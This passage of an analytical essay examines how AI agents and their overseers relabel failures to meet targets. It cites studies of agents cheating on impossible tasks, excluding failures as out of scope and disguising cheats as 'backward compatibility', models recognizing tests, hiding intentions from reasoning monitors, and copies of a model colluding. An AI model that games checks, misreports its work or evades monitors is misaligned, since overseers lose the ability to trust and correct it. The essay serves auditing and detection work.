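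To test for reclassification, the support company would plant two kinds of ticket. The first kind is within scope but too hard for the agent. In week 1 the agent excluded 60 of its 140 failures (43%), so it should exclude about 21 of 50 such tickets. The honest agent of week 2 should label nearly all of them failed. The second kind is out of scope, to check that the agent still uses the out-of-scope label when it should.

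Published tests cover the second kind better than the first. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, made 1,036 tasks impossible by removing tools that every successful run had used. Averaged across four sets of tasks, the models tried to carry on anyway in 23.5% to 73.9% of cases. The study also ran the original, solvable tasks, but it counted an agent that wrongly gave up the same as one that tried and failed. A support company needs to separate the two. *CURA* does report wrong refusals. Its agent refused 20 of 27 impossible tasks and none of the feasible ones. It attempted the other seven impossible tasks and claimed success on all of them.

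When Cheng and colleagues had people check 283 of their supposedly impossible tasks, 5.3% turned out to be possible, often because another tool could do the same job. At a similar error rate, two or three of the company's 50 hard tickets would have the wrong reference answer, and an honest agent would appear to have mislabeled them.

Agents may also recognize a test. Snorkel AI (2026), which runs a coding benchmark, found signs that Claude Fable 5 knew it was in a benchmark in 49.0% of trials, compared with 16.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. An agent that recognizes planted tickets might label only those honestly. Planted tickets should therefore be copies of old tickets with new names and dates.

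### Auditing flagged tickets and a random sample

In week 1, the agent misses its target if more than 11% of its 100 exclusions are wrong. Suppose reviewers read ten of the excluded tickets, chosen at random, and find that six were failures. The Wilson interval for the share of wrong exclusions is 31% to 83%, entirely above 11%, so ten tickets are enough to show that the agent missed its target. Clearing an honest agent takes a larger sample. If the ten tickets contain no errors, the upper limit is still 28%, and reviewers would need to read about 30 without an error to bring it below 12%.

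They should also read some of the 900 tickets that the agent did not exclude and the screen did not flag. Some may be wrongly labeled "resolved," and a screen for excessive exclusions would not find those.

An overseer might have a second AI model read the agents' transcripts. ImpossibleBench can test how well this works, because any agent that passes one of its impossible tasks has cheated. Zhong and colleagues gave transcripts to two Claude models, which caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42% to 65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks.

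Some of the missed cases resemble reclassification. One agent had to make a program stop using outdated names for its settings. The altered test required an outdated name to take priority, so the agent wrote code that gave it priority and called this "backward compatibility". The reviewing model accepted the explanation. A company that audited only the cases flagged by such a reviewer would miss the agents with the most convincing labels.

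AI reviewers can also report too much. The one built by Ma and colleagues found all 44 failures planted in 100 logs, but it also reported problems in 33 of the 56 logs with no planted failure. Some of those may have been real problems that nobody had planted, so the false positive rate is unknown until someone reads those logs. The detector in *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) wrongly flagged every model in one task for inspecting the system's build configuration, which was part of the assigned job of repairing a build failure.

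A fixed list of suspicious actions will also miss anything its writer didn't think of. *Hodoscope* (2026) instead compared about 7,000 actions by GPT-5 on ordinary coding tasks with about 26,000 on impossible ones, and picked out groups of actions that appeared only on the impossible tasks. These included edited tests and code written for particular tests. The support company could compare the logs of its planted hard tickets and its ordinary tickets in the same way.

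### Where agents are harder to test than companies

A developer can replace an agent's model overnight, whereas a company's habits may last for years. If a new version resolved 60% of billing disputes instead of 37.5%, its true success rate on week 1's tickets would be 89.2%, and 3.8 points of that genuine success would be unexpected under the old benchmark. Models also differ in how often they cheat. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of an Anthropic safety report, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of a set of impossible coding problems, compared with 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. When the models were told not to cheat, the rates were 20.0% and 37.5%, respectively. The company should run each new version on a stored set of reviewed tickets and refit the benchmark before relying on it.

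Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. If the agent misreads the rule on late refunds, it may wrongly exclude all 20 late refunds that week, which is closer to one independent error than to 20. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each group and ρ is the correlation between them. Suppose the 1,000 tickets fall into 50 types of 20 each, with a correlation of 0.3 within each type. The variance is 6.7 times as large, so the standard error of the number of exclusions rises from 6.2 to about 16, and the agent's excess falls from 9.7 standard errors to 3.7.

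Using several models does not make the runs fully independent. *Coding or Cheating?* ran eight models three times on each of 20 tasks and found that attempts to cheat clustered on the same tasks, especially those at the limit of what the models could solve. An analyst who treated all 480 runs as independent would be too confident. Ma and colleagues accounted for this by calculating some margins of error from whole models instead of single runs.

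Similarity between copies does even more to weaken the test of whether success rises with exclusions. McVay's test worked because companies differed in how much they put into special items. If every copy of an agent excludes the same share of its failures, most of the differences between batches come from the tickets, and the slope may tell us little about the agent. Varying the target makes that share vary. Similarity is also a reason not to let a copy of the agent review its labels. In *CoffeeBench*, GPT-6 Astra's revenue scheme went ahead in every run when the rival was another copy of the model and in none when the rival was Claude Sonnet 5.5.

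The benchmark can hide the reclassification if the company fits it to the agent's own past labels. If the agent has always excluded 10% of tickets, the benchmark will predict 100 exclusions, and the agent's count will look normal. If half of the training labels came from the agent and half from reviewers, the benchmark will predict 70, which hides half of the excess. Methods that look for unusual cases can fail for the same reason, as Chang and colleagues note. The company needs labels from blinded reviewers, or from before the agent had a target.

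The hardest problem arises if the company uses the screen in training. If it penalizes the agent for each flagged batch and the flags stop, the agent may have stopped excluding failures, or it may have learned to exclude them in ways the screen misses. The screen's results would be the same in both cases. Khursheed and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues, who found that reading a model's written reasoning caught far more cheating than watching its actions alone. But when developers trained a model against a monitor that read its reasoning, the model learned to hide its intentions.

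A detector can also get worse without anyone training against it. In the cheating experiments by Khursheed and colleagues, AI monitors caught a smaller share of the cheating by models that had first learned the principles than by the model that had not. Overseers should therefore remeasure a detector's accuracy after any major training.

The safest arrangement is to keep some checks out of training. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) studies organizations that train a shared model and may try to look more useful than they are. It recommends combining public measures with private ones and directing a limited audit budget at the participants with the most room to manipulate. Its evidence comes from simulations and a small image-recognition experiment, not from agents like the one at the support desk. For that agent, the equivalent would be a blinded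 random audit whose results never enter its training. The company would also have to avoid trying versions of the agent until one did well on the audit, since that is another way of training against it.

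## Testing whether AI developers and evaluators reclassify results

The company that runs the support desk also has a stake in the agent's success rate, and it decides which tickets to leave out of that rate. Developers who test their own models and outside evaluators who publish scores make similar choices. All of them are overseers, meaning people or organizations that set targets for an AI system or measure or report its performance. Like agents, overseers can meet a target by relabeling outcomes.

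### Where overseers have discretion

| Decision | Target | Flexible category | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which benchmark tasks count | A high score | "Invalid task" | Every task and result, with the date and reason for each exclusion |
| Which events are incidents | Few incidents | "Near miss" or "expected behavior" | All alerts and complaints, including those the company closed |
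| How severe an incident is | Few serious incidents | "Low severity" | A description of the harm, the severity rule and any edits to the rating |
| Which support cases are resolved | A high resolution rate | "Closed, customer stopped replying" | Transcripts and the customer's later contacts |
| Whether a model has crossed a risk threshold | Staying below it | "Not yet crossed" or "not caused by AI" | The definition in force, the measurements and the forecasts, including those for unreleased models |

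Many exclusions are correct. Zhong and colleagues discarded supposedly impossible coding tasks that turned out to be solvable, and their rule did not depend on how any model scored. A developer that checks only the tasks its own model failed will also find real faults, but it will keep equally faulty tasks that the model passed. The model's score will therefore rise even if every exclusion is justified.

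The published list of incidents does not reveal reclassification because, like Washington's daily crime count, it leaves out events recorded under a label that isn't counted, such as those the company called near misses.

### An error and a correction in Anthropic's risk reports

The best-documented cases come from Anthropic, which publishes reports on the risks of its models and lets outsiders review parts of them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credits the company with disclosing much that it didn't have to. Critics can find less when a developer publishes less, so these cases don't show that Anthropic reclassifies results more than its competitors do.

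The February 2026 report argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR also found that Anthropic's summary of the survey had counted one missing answer as a "no".

Counting a blank as a "no" misclassified an answer, but it is very unlikely to have changed the conclusion. If all 16 people had said no, the Wilson interval for the share of similar staff who would say yes would extend to 19%. With 15 answers, all "no", it would extend to 20%. The small sample was a much bigger problem, and METR also criticized the survey's framing and coarse answer options. It judged the evidence inadequate but agreed with the conclusion, partly because its own later evaluations supported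 it. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report. Nothing in METR's summary suggests that the miscount was deliberate, so it is best treated as an error.

The second case is a justified correction. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in this protection that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic had not noticed it earlier. When the company disclosed the gap in August 2026, it also raised its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report.

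The commentary calls this change "quiet", and The Next Web considers the gap the most serious thing in the document, although most coverage led with a different rating. These criticisms concern how prominently Anthropic presented the news. The change itself followed from a new fact about the safeguards and made the company's record look worse.

### Had AI doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress?

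The hardest case is the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for AI-accelerated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings two years' improvement at the baseline rate. Anthropic must "observe or expect" the doubling, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of it, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

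The second route leaves room for judgment about both the size of the acceleration and its cause. Anthropic attributed an earlier jump in capability, in Claude Mythos Preview, to human research. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic as saying that its interviews with the people involved were the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly" because the details were sensitive. Progress that a company attributes to people does not count toward the threshold. The public could not check Anthropic's attribution, although the company gave external reviewers additional information.

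Anthropic's public report of August 2026 said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

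METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from figures in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed it.

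On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. Zinner argues that allowing for expectations matters because, as the filing acknowledges, much of the evidence comes from "lagging indicators". Benchmark scores start to rise faster only after researchers have finished the work behind the improvement. A day earlier, the safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2 had concluded that the model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the safety report covers a single model and the prospectus covers where the company's research is heading.

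Four days before the announcement, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the redacted evidence. Zinner objects that outsiders cannot assess the determination because the filing omits the forecasts, the models they cover and the expected acceleration. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could accelerate other developers.

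Based on the public record, this is a disputed judgment. An estimate of 1.97 is below 2, so "not yet" was a defensible label in August, but the public version was wrong to omit how close the estimate was to 2 and how uncertain it was. The November determination did not need a new definition either, because the current policy, in effect since July, already allowed for expectations.

It is unclear how Anthropic applied the word "expect" in August. Anthropic thought its estimate of 1.97 was probably too high and was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025, so it may not have considered the test met even though it expected further acceleration. To tell whether Anthropic reclassified the result, an outsider would need its forecasts from both August and November. If the forecasts were nearly the same and only the label changed, the August label would look like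 reclassification, but if they had risen sharply, the November statement would be an ordinary update.

The dates are not enough to answer this question. The announcement came five days after METR's two reports and while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and either might have influenced it. Anthropic also had almost four more months of data than in mid-July.

### A simulation of companies that know they are being audited

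A regulator usually has to judge a series of reports from a company that knows how audits work. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulate this situation. They first released the benchmark in May and revised it in July. In each of 12 rounds, a simulated company reports a rate, such as the share of its moderation decisions that were correct, and the number of people the report covers. The auditor checks some rounds and flags a report if it differs from the true rate *m* by more than:

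1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

Here *r* is the reported rate and *n* is the number of people covered. At a rate of 50%, the tolerance is 3.1 percentage points for a report covering 1,000 people and 9.8 points for one covering 100. The test would therefore catch a company that exaggerates by 5 points in the first case but not the second.

The benchmark uses four measures. The first is the gap, which is the reported rate minus the true rate, averaged over the audited rounds. The second is time to detection, the first audited round in which the gap exceeds the tolerance, or 12 if it never does. The third is the number of people left out of the report multiplied by the size of the error, summed over the rounds. For example, a company that reports on 100 of 1,000 people and overstates the rate by 5 percentage points adds 900 × 0.05 = 45 per round. The fourth is the same calculation for people the report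 includes, but only in unaudited rounds.

The table gives the results for three of the company's strategies and three of the five audit rules:

| What the company does | Audits every third round | Same audits, plus a minimum of 500 people | Extra audits after a suspicious gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerates by 5 points in every round | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Exaggerates by 5 points and covers only 100 people | Missed | Caught | Missed |
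| Exaggerates only in rounds it knows will not be audited | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Under the first audit rule, when the report covered fewer people, the error measure for people in the report fell from 400 to 39, while the measure for people left out rose from zero to 534. An overseer who looked only at the first measure would think reporting had improved. Burnat and Davidson warn against adding the two measures or treating them as estimates of harm.

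Each remedy has a weakness. A minimum size also flags a company that really does serve few people. An auditor who kept a random schedule secret defeated the third strategy, catching the company in every run, whether it exaggerated all the time or guessed when the audits would come. But a secret schedule doesn't solve the problem of small samples.

In another strategy, which is closer to the choices made in a risk report, the company calculated five defensible versions of its rate each round and published the highest. This exaggerated the result by 4.5 points on average. Audits every third round caught this, but later than they caught a constant exaggeration. Detection took even longer when the auditor raised the tolerance to avoid false alarms over repeated checks.

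These results come from a simulation. Burnat and Davidson chose the size of the exaggeration and the sample sizes so that the strategies would work, and they did not fit the model to any real company. The simulated companies have no profits or penalties, so the results don't show which strategy a real company would choose or how often companies use any of them. The simulated auditor also knows the true rate exactly, whereas everyone in the dispute over Anthropic's threshold was trying to estimate it.

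### Why a regression cannot judge a few decisions

The earlier tests can work on a benchmark with hundreds of tasks or a support desk with thousands of tickets, but a developer may make only a handful of threshold decisions in a year. Distinguishing McVay's pattern from chance would have taken about 14,000 firm-years of data.

Suppose a developer has made eight threshold decisions, and an investigator tests whether it was more likely to decide "not crossed" when a crossing would have been burdensome. With eight decisions, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant. Even if the true correlation were 0.5, far stronger than McVay's 0.017, the test would detect it less than a quarter of the time.

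Counting the decisions doesn't help much either, because there is no reason to expect an even split. If honest reviewers were equally likely to decide either way, the chance of all eight decisions being "not crossed" would be about 1 in 256. If they would decide "not crossed" 80% of the time, it would be about 17%.

The eight decisions would not be independent, since the same staff probably made them using similar evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report, so the decisions from February and August were also not made under quite the same rules. Including other developers' decisions would add more definitions.

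### Fixing the definition and restating the result

When there are few cases, an outsider learns more by examining each decision closely. This is much easier if the overseer published the definition before seeing the result, including which models count, what the baseline is and how certain the overseer must be.

A company that could choose afterwards between measuring its researchers' output and measuring its overall progress could report a multiplier above or below 2. Kwa (2026) estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, based on the company's report that staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. The estimate assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with it. Anthropic's policy measures overall progress, which also depends on computing power, and Cotra estimates that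 doubling it might require researchers to work about ten times as fast.

Whether a threshold counts as crossed depends just as much on the certainty required. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's later estimate of the acceleration since October 2025 as 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval corresponds to roughly a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2, which would count as "crossed" under a rule that required a 25% chance but "not crossed" under one that required a crossing to be more likely than not. Two people may therefore agree about the evidence even if one finds a crossing "plausible" and the other leans against it.

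Precise definitions can encourage gaming. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulated companies that learn where a legal limit lies. When the rule was precise and machine-readable, 41.1% of them ended up just inside the limit, compared with 36.7% under a vaguer rule, and consumers suffered more harm. Combining unpredictable audits with a check on actual harm reduced both the clustering near the limit and the harm to consumers, without more auditing. These results are also synthetic, but they are a reason to keep an outcome measure alongside a precise threshold.

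An overseer sometimes has good reason to change a definition. Mowshowitz worries that developers will modify a threshold whenever crossing it seems harmless. Restating results under both definitions lets readers see how much the change mattered. Suppose a developer tests two models on the same 50 tasks. The old model passes 30 and the new one passes 32. Before publishing the new score, the developer drops ten tasks as invalid, and each model had passed two of those:

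| | Old model | New model | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 30 of 50 (60%) | 30 of 40 (75%) | 15 points |
| Old definition for both | 30 of 50 (60%) | 32 of 50 (64%) | 4 points |
| New definition for both | 28 of 40 (70%) | 30 of 40 (75%) | 5 points |

Most of the published improvement came from changing the definition. The new definition, with its exclusions, may well be better, but the developer should claim an improvement of only 4 or 5 points.

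Now suppose the old model had passed six of the ten excluded tasks instead of two. Its score under the new definition would be 24 of 40, or 60%, and the improvement would be 15 points, compared with 4 under the old definition. That would be a reason to ask whether someone chose the exclusions by looking at what the new model had failed. An outsider could then run a known correct solution on each excluded task. If the solution fails the task's tests, the task is faulty.

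METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress also depends on what it counts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier Anthropic document put the acceleration at about 1.7, and that adding recent internal models raised it to 1.9. Including models from all developers lowers it to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. Other analysis choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the policy counted only that part, the figure would be about 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.7.

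### Publishing exclusions and blinding reviewers

Overseers should also publish what they left out. For a benchmark, that means the excluded tasks, the reason for excluding each one, and the models' results on them. For incidents, it could be a count of closed alerts by reason, with enough detail for an outsider to choose some to inspect. If the evidence is secret, the overseer can at least describe what is missing. For example, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know that the missing evidence includes forecasts for future models.

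Finally, outsiders can label the cases again without knowing the original decision. To check a decision about a threshold, each reviewer would get the threshold's definition and a file of evidence with the company's conclusion removed. Reviewers would see files from different months, and if possible from different developers, in random order. They may still recognize a model from its scores, so they should record whether they did.

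This method works with few cases because an overseer can add reviewers even when there are no more decisions to review. Suppose a company labels a model "not crossed", but nine of ten reviewers who read the file decide that the model crossed the threshold. The Wilson interval for the share of similar reviewers who would agree with the nine is 60% to 98%, so the company's label is probably a minority view. If the reviewers split evenly, the definition is too vague or the evidence too weak to call the label wrong. All ten can still make the same mistake if the company chose what went into the file, so someone independent should assemble it. METR came closer to this than most outsiders could. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, although Anthropic could decline individual requests and the reviewers knew whose decision they were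 judging.
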